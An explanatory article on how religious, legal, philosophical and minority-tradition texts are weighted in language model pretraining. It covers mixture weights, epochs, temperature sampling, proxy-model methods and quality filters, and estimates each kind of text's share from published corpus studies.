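# Religious, legal, philosophical and minority-tradition texts in language model pretraining, and how to weight them

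## What does it mean to weight a text in training?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a huge body of writing, mostly web pages, and its developers decide how much of each kind of writing to include. A small part of that writing concerns how people ought to live, including scripture and sermons, statutes and court judgments, works of philosophy, and the teachings of communities too small to publish much. The influence of such writing on a model depends partly on its weight, meaning its share of the training text. Developers mostly set weights for other purposes, such as improving code or mathematics, and the weight of moral writing tends to be a by-product.

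### The stages of training

Models process text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word, and the ratio differs in other languages. The King James Bible has around 780,000 words, or a little over a million tokens.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model's internal numbers, its parameters, start out random. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that does come next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts, styles of argument and most of its other knowledge. The K2 Team, a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that publishes its training recipes in full, pretrained the largest model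 in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens. These came from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Much of this material was synthetic, meaning that other models had generated it.

Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, more selective mixture. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than posttraining. Midtraining for the largest K2-Horizon model used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning, code and instructions than in pretraining.

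Post-training then turns the result into an assistant, using example answers and feedback. The K2 Team trained separate copies of the model on tasks in five areas, such as search and scientific reasoning, with an automatic check scoring each attempt. It merged the copies and finished by training the merged model on about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. A text can have one weight in pretraining, another in midtraining and none in post-training. Researchers who cannot afford a full run often use continued pretraining, which gives a finished model more next-token training on text they choose.

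### Why influence follows share

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. It is zero if the model was certain and right, about 0.7 if it gave even odds, and about 4.6 if it gave one chance in a hundred. The algorithm tries to lower the average over all tokens, and grouping the tokens by source turns that average into a weighted sum:

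L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

Here L₁ is the average loss on the first source, and w₁ is that source's mixture weight, the share of all training tokens that come from it. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) sets up the problem in the same way, with each source sampled according to its weight. The adjustment to the parameters at each step is also a weighted sum. Each source contributes a change that would better predict its own text, multiplied by its weight. The formula doesn't account for a token's importance, so a token from the Sermon on the Mount counts as much as a token from a shop's returns policy.

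In experiments, how well a model memorizes a text has depended on how often the text appears relative to the rest of the corpus. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions, each between zero and 256 times. The insertions were identical, but they made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and the models trained on the smaller corpus memorized them better.

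The relation is only rough, though. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) models each source as a set of skills, some common and some rare. Sources largely share the common skills, such as grammar and basic logic, so a model learns a good deal about reading scripture from other texts. The rare, specialized skills differ from source to source and compete for the model's limited capacity, and the weights determine how much of it each source's skills get.

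That competition can produce thresholds. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%. At a 20% share, longer training barely helped, even after the model had seen each biography some 200 times. Larger models have lower thresholds, and today's leading models are much larger than this one. The biographies were also hard to learn because they were random facts that nothing else in the corpus supported. Still, the result shows that a small share of the mixture doesn't always produce even a small amount of learning.

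### Weights, sizes and epochs

Three quantities fix how often a model sees a source: the mixture weight w, the size of the source n in tokens, and the training budget D, which is the total number of tokens in the run. The run takes wD tokens from the source. The source has only n tokens to give, so the number of full passes through it, called epochs, is

epochs = wD / n

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and describes the difficulty of choosing w for scarce text. If w is too low, the model gets too little exposure to the source. If w is too high, the model trains on the same pages so often that it begins to memorize them and gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind.

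Token-proportional training is the special case in which each source's weight equals its share of the available text. If all the sources together hold N tokens, then w = n/N. The formula becomes (n/N) × D/n, so every source gets D/N epochs, whatever its size. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe this as a common default in large-scale training. Its practical merit is that it minimizes the number of times the most-repeated source repeats. The average number of epochs, weighted by source size, is always D/N, so any other weighting puts some sources above that figure and others below it. Uniform sampling, a common alternative, gives every source the same weight, so the smallest source repeats the most.

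Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens of text, of which one billion are moral writing, and a training budget of 2,000 billion tokens. Upsampling the moral writing means giving it more weight than its share of the available text. The table compares a mixture that weights each kind of text by its share with one that upsamples the moral writing tenfold and reduces everything else by the same proportion.

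| Source | Size n (billion tokens) | Proportional weight | Epochs | Upsampled weight | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 900 | 90% | 2 | 89.2% | 1.98 |
| Code | 99 | 9.9% | 2 | 9.8% | 1.98 |
| Moral writing | 1 | 0.1% | 2 | 1% | 20 |

Upsampling a small source barely affects the other sources. Almost the only drawback is that the small source gets repeated, and the repetition increases with the training budget. At the same 1% weight, a run of 10,000 billion tokens would go through the moral writing 100 times.

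Training recipes often depart from proportional weighting. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list every source they used, with its size and number of epochs. Their first phase drew on about 16.35 trillion tokens of raw text to build a pool of 23.05 trillion, so proportional weights would have given every source about 1.4 epochs. English Wikipedia, with 10 billion tokens, got five epochs, supplying 50 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the pool. A selection of high-scoring German web pages got 8.4 epochs. Quality filters, small models that score web pages, had already sorted the English web text into tiers, and two medium tiers of more than two trillion tokens each got zero epochs. The sizes are approximate, and the run used only about 20 trillion tokens of the pool, so the actual number of passes was slightly lower. The team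 set its mixture using seven categories, including code, mathematics, reasoning and German, but had no separate category for religion, law or philosophy.

### Which texts, and why their volume misleads

Normative text is religious, legal, philosophical or minority-tradition writing that states or argues how people should act. A sermon on forgiveness and a ruling on negligence are both normative text, but a history of the Reformation mostly is not. The term covers customs schedules as well as homicide statutes, because both tell people what to do, so a large volume of law may contain little moral argument. Much normative text belongs to a moral tradition, which is a community's continuing body of teaching, argument and practice about how to live. Theravada Buddhism and Jewish law are examples. A tradition's primary texts are its founding or authoritative works, and its commentary is everything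 that discusses them, from medieval rulings to forum posts.

Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, argues that religious texts express values that matter to a culture, and that models tend to reproduce the values in their training data. If so, the amount of religious text in the training data affects which values a model reproduces. But the length of a text is a poor guide to its importance, and founding texts are short. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, one copy of the King James Bible makes up about one token in every 15 million. A million retail product pages of 300 words each contain nearly 400 times as many words as the Bible.

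A text's volume in the data also doesn't follow the number of people who live by it. Hutchinson searched the main archive of research papers on language processing for the names of sacred works. "Bible" returned at least 1,920 results and "Quran" at least 291. The Talmud, central to a religion of about 15 million people, returned 21 or 22; the Tripitaka, the canon of a religion of about 500 million, returned seven; and the Daozang, the Taoist canon, returned none. These figures count mentions by researchers in a largely English-language archive and don't directly measure training data. Scripture can also be overrepresented, since researchers have long used Bible translations as convenient raw material for languages with little other text. Hutchinson reports that auditors found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages in an early version of one web corpus, and scripture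 may well have too much weight in some of them.

### Three things "underweighted" could mean

Someone who complains that a model underweights Jewish law might mean any of three failures. The model may fail to recall the texts, so that when asked what the Talmud teaches about returning lost property, it gets the passage wrong or invents one. It may fail to reason within the tradition. For example, when asked whether an observant Jew may ride an elevator that stops at every floor on the Sabbath, it quotes the right sources but cannot weigh them as a rabbinic authority would. Or it may not draw on the tradition unless asked to. When a user asks whether to warn a friend about a colleague's reputation, the answer doesn't mention the large Jewish literature on harmful speech, even though the model could summarize that literature on request.

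A model that succeeds at one of these may fail at another. Wei and colleagues measured recall, meaning how well models reproduce inserted text, but a model could recite a code of law perfectly and still apply it badly. People, in turn, may argue competently within a tradition while misquoting its scripture. Unprompted use is the hardest to trace back to how texts were weighted in pretraining, because post-training shapes what an assistant volunteers. If a chatbot never mentions the Buddhist precepts, its pretraining data may have contained too little about them, or its developers may have trained it to keep religion out of answers unless the user brings it up. More scripture in pretraining would help only in the first case.

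### The worry and the main reason to doubt it

The strongest form of the worry is that a source's influence tracks its share of tokens, which tracks how much a community and its commentators have put on the web. Hardly anyone would defend that as a measure of how much a moral tradition ought to count. Developers also cannot claim that the proportional default is neutral, since they abandon it whenever they care about the result, as Droste and colleagues' treatment of Wikipedia and German text shows, so leaving the Buddhist canon at its natural share is also a choice. If a developer wants its model to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view", the aim that Fortune (2025) reports from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, token counts set the initial weights unless someone chooses others.

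The best reason to doubt that the weight of a famous scripture matters much is that the model also learns the scripture from other pages. People quote, paraphrase and argue with it, even in texts that no one would classify as religious. If a run of 15 trillion tokens consists of pages averaging 1,000 tokens, and one page in 10,000 quotes or discusses the Bible, the run contains 1.5 million such pages. Five extra epochs of the Bible itself would add five more readings of each verse, which would matter little for the best-known verses but might make a real difference for obscure ones.

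*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) offers some support. It tested how often 56 models could supply the next word after a short fragment from 37 well-known works, including the Bible, the Bhagavad Gita, the Analects of Confucius, the US Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Works that were easy for one model were usually easy for the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.906 between pairs of models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nikolić takes this as a sign that famous texts are about equally present in every large training corpus. The correlation was only 0.428 for four obscure works, but a ranking of four items can vary widely by chance. Some famous works may also be easier because their prose is more predictable. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that differences between developers'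 training mixtures cause some models to learn these works much better than others.

However, this evidence concerns only the recall of famous works. The list began with three titles that one model had memorized well, and an AI system suggested the rest. It includes the Book of Mormon but not the Quran, the Talmud or any Buddhist scripture. A tradition that few outsiders write about has no large body of commentary to make up for a small primary text, so the weight given to its own writing may determine nearly all the exposure a model gets to it.

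## How much religious, legal and philosophical text do models read?

Religion is about as common a subject on the English-language web as science. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of web pages into 24 topics. Religion made up 4.8% of the text, Science and Technology 4.1%, and Crime and Law 3.1%. An equal split would give each topic about 4.2%. Since models learn mostly from web pages, religious and legal writing as a whole is more than a tiny part of what they read. Particular kinds of it may still be rare, but the topic labels are too broad to show which.

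### A census of web pages

The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open training corpora. Rule-based filtering and deduplication had cut 1.6 trillion raw tokens to 200 billion. Wettig and colleagues drafted their topics from existing web directories, had a large language model label sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading the results. Labeling the whole corpus with that model would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to imitate it, first on a million labels from a weaker model and then on 80,000 from the large one. Each page got one label, for its most prominent topic.

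On test pages, the classifier agreed with the large model 93.5% of the time overall and 87.1% of the time on its worst topic. These figures exclude the 14% of pages on which the large model was less than 75% confident. If religion was the worst topic, and the classifier missed 13% of religious pages without wrongly adding any, religion's true share would be about 5.5% instead of 4.8%, which is too small a difference to affect the main finding.

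The definitions are a bigger problem. The Religion label includes spirituality and applies to any page on the subject, whether or not the page argues about how to live. A parish's schedule of services and a shop's page selling rosaries both count. Across the corpus, product pages make up 11.5% of the text, and lists of links and headlines make up another 7.9%. A page's topic has little bearing on its format. If religious pages follow this pattern, about a fifth of the religious text is catalogs and listings.

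Crime and Law has the same weakness. It covers law enforcement, so it includes news reports of burglaries, but lawsuits over money go under Finance and Business and lawmaking goes under Politics. Philosophy has no topic of its own. The appendix that defines the topics puts it under Literature, along with literary criticism and linguistics. Literature makes up 4.9% of the text, so philosophy makes up less than that, probably far less. Some moral writing also falls under other topics. A rabbi's advice on marriage might count as Social Life, and an essay on abortion as Politics.

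A 4.8% share is a lot of text at the scale of current training. Ten trillion tokens of web pages with this composition would include about 480 billion tokens of religious text. Developers usually filter for quality first, which changes the shares.

### Collections with named sources

Some corpora consist of named collections, so law and philosophy can be counted separately. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential example, combines 22 sources into 825 GiB (about 886 GB) of mostly English text. Its legal source, FreeLaw, holds opinions from US federal and state courts. Its philosophical source, PhilPapers, holds open-access philosophy publications. Its three book collections hold pirated modern titles (Books3), books by unpublished authors (BookCorpus2) and older works (Project Gutenberg).

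Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built a more recent corpus, *The Common Pile v0.1*, from 30 sources of public domain or openly licensed text. They cleaned the text and trained two models on a reweighted version. The table gives the parts of both corpora most likely to contain normative text. An epoch count of 0.25 means the mixture used a quarter of the source.

| Corpus | Source | Size | Epochs | Share of mixture |
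|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | US court opinions (FreeLaw) | 51.2 GiB | 1.5 | 6.12% |
| The Pile | Philosophy publications (PhilPapers) | 2.4 GiB | 2 | 0.38% |
| The Pile | Books3 | 101.0 GiB | 1.5 | 12.07% |
| The Pile | Project Gutenberg | 10.9 GiB | 2.5 | 2.17% |
| The Pile | BookCorpus2 | 6.3 GiB | 1.5 | 0.75% |
| Common Pile | US court decisions | 77.5 GB | 1 | 1.94% |
| Common Pile | US government publications | 36.1 GB | 0.25 | 0.23% |
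| Common Pile | US federal regulatory documents | 5.1 GB | 6 | 0.76% |
| Common Pile | UK parliamentary debates | 9.6 GB | 6 | 1.44% |
| Common Pile | US patents | 661.1 GB | 0.25 | 4.13% |
| Common Pile | US books from before 1929 | 46.3 GB | 1 | 1.16% |
| Common Pile | Library of Congress books | 35.6 GB | 0.25 | 0.22% |
| Common Pile | Project Gutenberg | 20.1 GB | 1 | 0.50% |

Language models train on far more legal than philosophical text. In the Pile, court opinions got 16 times the weight of philosophy publications. The Common Pile has no philosophy collection, but its largest academic source, a set of about 6.3 million openly licensed papers, has subject labels. Of these, 27,518 are labeled philosophy and 30,888 law, each less than half a percent, while more than 2.4 million are labeled medicine. The whole set made up 27.4% of the training mixture. If philosophy papers are of average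 length, they supplied about 0.12% of the training text, and much academic philosophy is about logic, mind or language rather than conduct.

Neither corpus has a separate source for religion. The old books surely contain a lot of religious text, since nineteenth-century publishers printed many sermons and works of theology, but neither group sorted its books by subject. The three book collections in the Common Pile part of the table together made up 1.9% of the mixture, so the religious text in them can't have exceeded that share.

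A third corpus, *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), adds other languages and legal systems. It contains about two trillion tokens of openly usable text. US case law accounts for 36.4 billion tokens (1.8%), and two large collections of European Union documents account for 96.7 billion (4.8%). The EU publishes its laws in 24 languages, so a single directive can appear 24 times. More than half of the corpus's legal and administrative text, 200.5 billion tokens, comes from the US patent office. A patent is a legal document but mostly describes an invention, so it is worth checking how much of the "law" in a list of training sources is patents.

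The three corpora roughly agree on the size of US case law. At the Pile's average of 0.293 tokens per byte, its court opinions come to about 16 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues count 19.4 billion. The higher figure from Langlais and colleagues combines two archives that may overlap. Each group also splits text into tokens differently. The lowest estimate is about 15,000 times the length of the King James Bible.

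### Primary texts and commentary

Founding texts make up almost none of this volume. The table gives rough lengths for six works or bodies of work, and the share of a 15-trillion-token training run that a single copy of each would make up. Word counts vary by edition, and the token figures assume four tokens for every three words, as in English. Hebrew, Arabic and Pali originals usually have more tokens per word.

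| Work | Approximate words | Approximate tokens | One copy, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| King James Bible | 780,000 | 1.0 million | 1 in 15 million |
| Quran, in English translation | 150,000 | 0.2 million | 1 in 75 million |
| Babylonian Talmud, original text | 1.8 million | 2.4 million | 1 in 6 million |
| Pali Canon, original text | 2.5 million | 3.3 million | 1 in 4.5 million |
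| Aristotle, all surviving works | 1 million | 1.3 million | 1 in 11 million |
| Kant, *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* | 30,000 | 40,000 | 1 in 375 million |

All six together would make up about one token in 1.8 million. In the much smaller corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, the religious pages hold 9.6 billion tokens, as many as more than 9,000 Bibles. Nearly all of that must be commentary or other writing about religious life. The imbalance is even greater in law. The US Constitution with its amendments has about 7,600 words, or 10,000 tokens, and the court decisions in the Common Pile are nearly two million times as long.

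Weighting religion or law in training therefore mostly means weighting commentary. What a model learns about Christianity comes mainly from sermons, devotional blogs and arguments in comment sections, written mostly in the last 30 years by people with internet access. Whether that is a defect depends on the tradition. Jewish and common-law traditions treat later rulings as part of the law, while some Protestants would want scripture to count for much more than what people have written about it.

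Scripture also exists online in many copies, and developers remove most duplicates before training. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive words). They don't report how this rule affected scripture, but we can predict some of its effects with arithmetic.

Two plain files of the same Bible translation would count as duplicates, and only one would survive. Two different translations would both survive, because they rarely share 20 words in a row. Quoting a verse wouldn't get a sermon removed either. The best-known verse in the Gospel of John has 25 words in the King James version, so it accounts for only six of the 981 runs of 20 words in a 1,000-word sermon, far below the limit.

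Some complete copies would remain. If a web page has an 800-word chapter of scripture and 100 words of the site's own introduction, 781 of its 881 runs lie entirely within the chapter. That is 89%, just under the limit, so the page would stay even if the corpus already held the chapter. Copies in scanned books are even more likely to remain, because one misread word in every hundred stops about 20% of the runs from matching. A collection of digitized nineteenth-century books could therefore keep several printings of the same Bible.

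Deduplication reduces the number of complete copies of a text but removes almost no quotation or commentary. It removes far more text for a widely copied scripture than for a rare one, which may have had only one copy. The 4.8% share for religion comes from a corpus that had already been deduplicated in this way, so repeated Bibles probably don't explain it.

### An estimate for Christianity

The only figure for a single religion comes from Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, a group that tests how scripture affects models. Hwang estimates that the leading models have absorbed the equivalent of about 15 English Wikipedias of Christian thought, according to Drexel's *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, an opinion piece arguing that AI developers should draw on religion. The article doesn't explain how Hwang made the estimate or define "Christian thought", which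 could mean theology alone or everything Christians have written about their faith.

We can use the web census to check whether the number is reasonable. The size of English Wikipedia depends on the year and on how much of each page a developer keeps. The version in the Pile is 6.38 GiB, or about two billion tokens, while Droste and colleagues counted 10 billion in theirs. So fifteen Wikipedias would be between 30 billion and 150 billion tokens.

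Langlais and colleagues report that recent, publicly documented models were trained on 14 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. If only a third of a 15-trillion-token run were ordinary web text with the composition that Wettig and colleagues found, and the rest were code, mathematics, synthetic text and other material, the run would contain 240 billion tokens of religious web pages. Hwang's figure would be right if 13% to 63% of those tokens were Christian thought. Most religious writing in English is probably Christian, though much of it is announcements and listings, so Hwang's estimate is plausible and may be too low.

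This agreement is weak support, because the range for Wikipedia alone spans a factor of five, and a broader or narrower definition of Christian thought could shift the answer by another factor of five. The check does rule out a wildly inflated figure. At 30 billion to 150 billion tokens, Christian thought would make up 0.2% to 1% of the run, comparable to or larger than all US case law.

### Religious text by faith

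The census has one label for all religions, so it doesn't show how the 4.8% divides among them. The languages in Common Corpus give an indirect view, since many traditions have most of their older literature in one language.

| Language | Tokens in Common Corpus (billions) |
|---|---|
| English | 968.8 |
| Latin | 36.0 |
| Maltese | 3.6 |
| Arabic | 2.7 |
| Hebrew | 0.8 |
| Persian | 0.7 |
| Hindi | 0.5 |
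| Yiddish | 0.5 |

Latin, the historical language of the Catholic Church, has 13 times as much text as Arabic. In the public-domain books alone, Latin has 27.2 billion tokens and Arabic has 0.3 billion. Sanskrit, Pali and Tibetan are not among the 50 languages with the most text, so each has less than about 0.35 billion tokens. The same is true of Thai, Burmese and Sinhala, the main languages of three countries where most people are Theravada Buddhists.

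These numbers depend more on who digitized and published text than on how much a tradition wrote. Langlais and colleagues took their historical books and newspapers mostly from institutions in the United States and the European Union. The corpus contains more Maltese, a language with roughly half a million speakers, than Arabic, almost certainly because the EU translates its laws into Maltese. Language is also only a rough guide to religion. Latin books include medicine, law and astronomy, and plenty of Arabic text has nothing to do with Islam. Commercial developers, who also use copyrighted web pages, may have much more Arabic, Hindi and Thai than this corpus does.

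Much of what models read about Islam, Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism is in English. Even if a large tradition has a small share of this text, that share can be more than anyone could read in a lifetime. To illustrate the scale, suppose nine-tenths of the religious text on the English-language web is Christian. In 10 trillion tokens of web pages, the other tenth would come to 48 billion tokens. If a tenth of that concerned Buddhism, a model would read 4.8 billion tokens about it, well over a thousand times the length of the Pali Canon.

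Topic labels don't show who wrote a text. A count by subject would include English pages about Buddhism from meditation apps, travel guides and introductory courses, many of them written by people outside the tradition. Those English pages include nothing by a monk in Myanmar who writes in Burmese. For reasoning as adherents do, what matters is how much text comes from people who work within the tradition, and no topic label measures that.

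### Which kinds of text are scarce

English-language Christianity isn't scarce by any of these measures. US case law is plentiful too, but its share is smaller in larger training runs, which have grown much faster than the archive of court decisions. Court opinions made up 6.12% of the Pile, but a single pass through the Common Pile's 19.4 billion tokens of court opinions would supply only 0.13% of a 15-trillion-token run. News, legal blogs and law firms' pages add more legal text, and they grow with the web.

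Academic philosophy is also a small source, and its share shrinks as training runs grow. The Pile's philosophy collection has roughly 0.75 billion tokens. One pass through it would be 0.005% of a 15-trillion-token run, a small fraction of its share of the Pile. Books, encyclopedias and forums also contain philosophy, so a model's full exposure is larger, though nobody has measured it. Famous philosophers' books are short, but there is plenty of commentary on them. The shortage is more serious for recent work in ethics, which few people discuss outside journals.

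Most non-Christian religions fall in between, with little text in their own languages in open corpora and an unknown but probably substantial amount in English. The smallest traditions lack substantial text in either. In a few small languages, Bible translations make up much of the available text, so the local tradition may have less text than Christianity even there. A community whose entire written teaching fills 50 books of 100,000 words each would contribute about 6.7 million tokens, or one in 2.2 million in a 15-trillion-token run, even if every book were online and survived cleaning.

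## How are mixture weights chosen, and what does this do to religion and law?

Proportional weighting is a common default, but published training recipes rarely follow it strictly. Their effect on religious, legal and philosophical text depends on how they depart from it. Even a developer who does follow it samples in proportion to the text left after filtering, and filtering has already changed the shares of religion and law.

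### Weights set by hand

At first, developers chose the weights themselves. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI gave Wikipedia 3% of the mixture, although it made up about 0.6% of the available tokens, and used less than half of the filtered web pages. The Pile likewise gave more epochs to the sources its developers considered better, which left US court opinions almost exactly at their natural share and raised the share of academic philosophy by about a third.

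Nobody could tell whether these were good choices without training the model again with other weights. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of mixing methods that tuning by trial and error took several full or nearly full training runs. That is too expensive for large models. Researchers have since developed formulas that set the weights without trial runs, and methods that run the trials on much smaller models.

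### Temperature sampling

The best-known formula is temperature sampling, which makes the weights more equal than the shares. If sᵢ is the share of the available text that comes from source i, its weight at temperature T is

wᵢ = sᵢ^(1/T) / (s₁^(1/T) + s₂^(1/T) + … + sₖ^(1/T))

At T = 1, each source's weight equals its share of the text, and as T grows, the weights approach equality. Suppose one source makes up 99% of the text and another makes up 1%.

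| Temperature | Weight of the large source | Weight of the small source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 1.43 | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 3.33 | 79.9% | 20.1% |

At the highest of these temperatures, the small source gets 20 times its proportional weight and repeats about 25 times as often as the large one. A related rule, UniMax, weights all sources equally but limits how many times each can repeat.

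Chen and colleagues list eight multilingual models whose developers used temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33. The developers aimed to balance languages and did not consider moral traditions, but the formula can still change how much scripture a model is trained on. Where Bible translations dominate a small language's text, raising that language's weight also raises the Bible's. On English web topics the formula would have little effect, because the topics are already similar in size. In the web census described earlier, a temperature of 2 would move Religion from 4.8% to 4.6% and Crime and Law from 3.1% to 3.7%.

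### Letting small models decide

The other approach is to train small stand-ins for the final model, called proxy models, and derive the weights from their results. DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, uses two. The first trains with default weights and serves as a reference. While the second trains, an algorithm compares the two models' losses on every source and shifts weight toward the sources where the second model's loss most exceeds the reference's. The average of these weights over training becomes the mixture for the large model. DoReMi uses a reference because some text, such as a list of serial numbers, is hard for any model to predict. Both models do badly on such text, so the gap between them stays small and the text gets little extra weight.

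DoReMi aims to keep the model from falling behind on any source, and it uses no test questions to do so. Of these methods, it therefore comes closest to guaranteeing protection for small bodies of text. But a tradition benefits only if the developer has made its writing a separate source. If Buddhist texts are part of a source called "web pages", any loss on them is hidden in the average for that source.

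RegMix, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, uses hundreds of proxy models, and several later methods build on it. The name refers to regression, which means fitting a formula that predicts one quantity from others. Wettig and colleagues adapted the method to their 24 web topics, in four steps:

1. They drew 512 random mixtures of the topics, scattered around the natural shares after evening these out with a temperature of 2.
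2. For each mixture, they trained a model with 50 million parameters on one billion tokens and measured its loss on the correct answers to a set of test questions. All 512 models together took about twice as much computing time as one of the larger models that the team trained afterwards.
3. They fitted a regression model, built from many small decision trees, that predicts the test loss from the 24 weights. In a check on 50 mixtures left out of the fit, the predicted ranking had a correlation of about 0.9 with the real one.
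4. They searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, trying half a million candidates in each of 15 rounds. A penalty discouraged mixtures far from the natural shares. No topic could exceed 6.5 times its natural share, so that the final models would not see any page twice.

### Religion and law in a tuned mixture

The test questions came from two widely used benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday activity. Wettig and colleagues tuned one mixture for each benchmark and one for both together. The table shows each mixture's shares for the topics that contain the most moral writing, with Science and Technology for comparison. The last row shows the average score on nine benchmarks for a model of about 1.4 billion parameters trained on each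 mixture.

| Topic (% of text) | Natural share | Tuned for MMLU | Tuned for HellaSwag | Tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Crime and Law | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Literature, including philosophy | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Social Life | 4.8 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Science and Technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 |
| *Average score* | *51.6* | *52.1* | *51.2* | *53.7* |

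Tuning for both benchmarks cut Religion's weight by a third and raised that of Crime and Law by about a fifth. Science and Technology rose sixfold, almost to the limit. Literature fell the most of these topics, by nearly three quarters, and any philosophy on the web presumably fell with it. The rise in law comes from MMLU, where professional law is the largest subject.

The fall in Religion doesn't show that religious pages harm a model's test results. Weights must add up to 100%, so a gain for one topic reduces the share left for the rest. In the mixture for MMLU, Science and Technology went from 4.1% to 26.3%. If every other topic had shrunk by the same proportion, Religion would have ended at 3.7%, which was its actual weight. Social Life, by contrast, almost vanished. It covers family, relationships and community, so it probably includes a good deal of practical moral advice.

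Small differences in the table may be noise. The joint mixture, chosen for both benchmarks, gives Religion less weight than either separate mixture does, which is odd if the search was tracking a real effect. Wettig and colleagues warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models. The joint mixture also lowered some scores even though it raised the average. On Social IQa, which tests reasoning about social situations, the model trained on it scored 47.8, against 49.9 for the natural mixture.

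### The weights inside quality filters

A quality filter changes topic shares even if nobody sets topic weights, because it keeps a larger fraction of the pages on some topics than on others. Wettig and colleagues measured this for two popular filters, using each to select the best-scoring 30 billion tokens out of 200 billion.

| Topic (% of text) | Natural share | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
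|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Crime and Law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Literature, including philosophy | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Science and Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |

Both filters raised the share of religious text but removed most of it. FineWeb-Edu kept about 25% of the religious text and 11% of the text on crime and law. The other filter kept 18% and 16%, respectively.

The two filters define quality differently. FineWeb-Edu scores a page's educational value using a small model trained to imitate a large language model's ratings. DCLM-fasttext scores a page by how closely its words and word pairs resemble those in a reference collection, which is mostly conversations with the chatbot GPT-4, along with posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

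Nobody has traced why this leads to different results for religion, but the definitions suggest a reason. A Bible study guide, an introduction to Ramadan and an article on the Reformation are meant to teach, so they should score well on educational value, but few such texts read like a conversation with a chatbot. Much of Crime and Law is probably news about arrests and trials, which has little educational value in the usual sense. But legal questions are common in chats and explainer forums, which may be why DCLM-fasttext kept more of Crime and Law.

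The filters also select for different formats. FineWeb-Edu raised encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2% of the text, and cut comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4% and personal blogs from 22.9% to 16.2%. DCLM-fasttext raised comment sections to 12.4%, personal blogs to 26% and speech transcripts from 2.5% to 5.1%. If religious pages follow the same pattern, FineWeb-Edu leaves a model with more writing about religions, and DCLM-fasttext leaves it with more sermons, testimony and argument from their practitioners. Writing about religions should help more with recall, and writing by practitioners should help more with reasoning within a tradition, so the filter that keeps a larger share of religious text isn't necessarily better.

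Test scores seem to constrain the weight of religion very little. In another experiment, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's topic shares but picked pages at random within each topic. The average score was 52.4 with the FineWeb-Edu shares (8.1% religion), 51.8 with the DCLM-fasttext shares (5.7%), and 53.7 with the mixture tuned for both benchmarks (3.2%), compared with 51.6 for the natural mixture. In 10 trillion tokens of web pages, the difference between 3.2% and 8.1% is 490 billion tokens, more than three times the highest estimate of how much Christian thought leading models have been trained on.

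Developers can combine the two techniques, using a tuned mixture to set each topic's share of the text and a filter to select pages within each topic. This worked better than either technique alone. With FineWeb-Edu, it raised the average score from 54.2 to 56.2, and it would have brought Religion's share back down to about 3.2%.

### Olmo 3 and its successors

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI applied these ideas to a full-scale open model. The team drew a mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.3 trillion, so proportional weights would have given every source about 0.64 epochs. Web pages with mathematics got about 4.5 epochs and code about three, while general web pages got 0.55. Wikipedia, which earlier recipes gave extra weight, got about 0.7. The team also tuned weights within the general web pages, using the 24 topics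 defined by Wettig and colleagues, and the result strongly favored science, mathematics, technology and software development.

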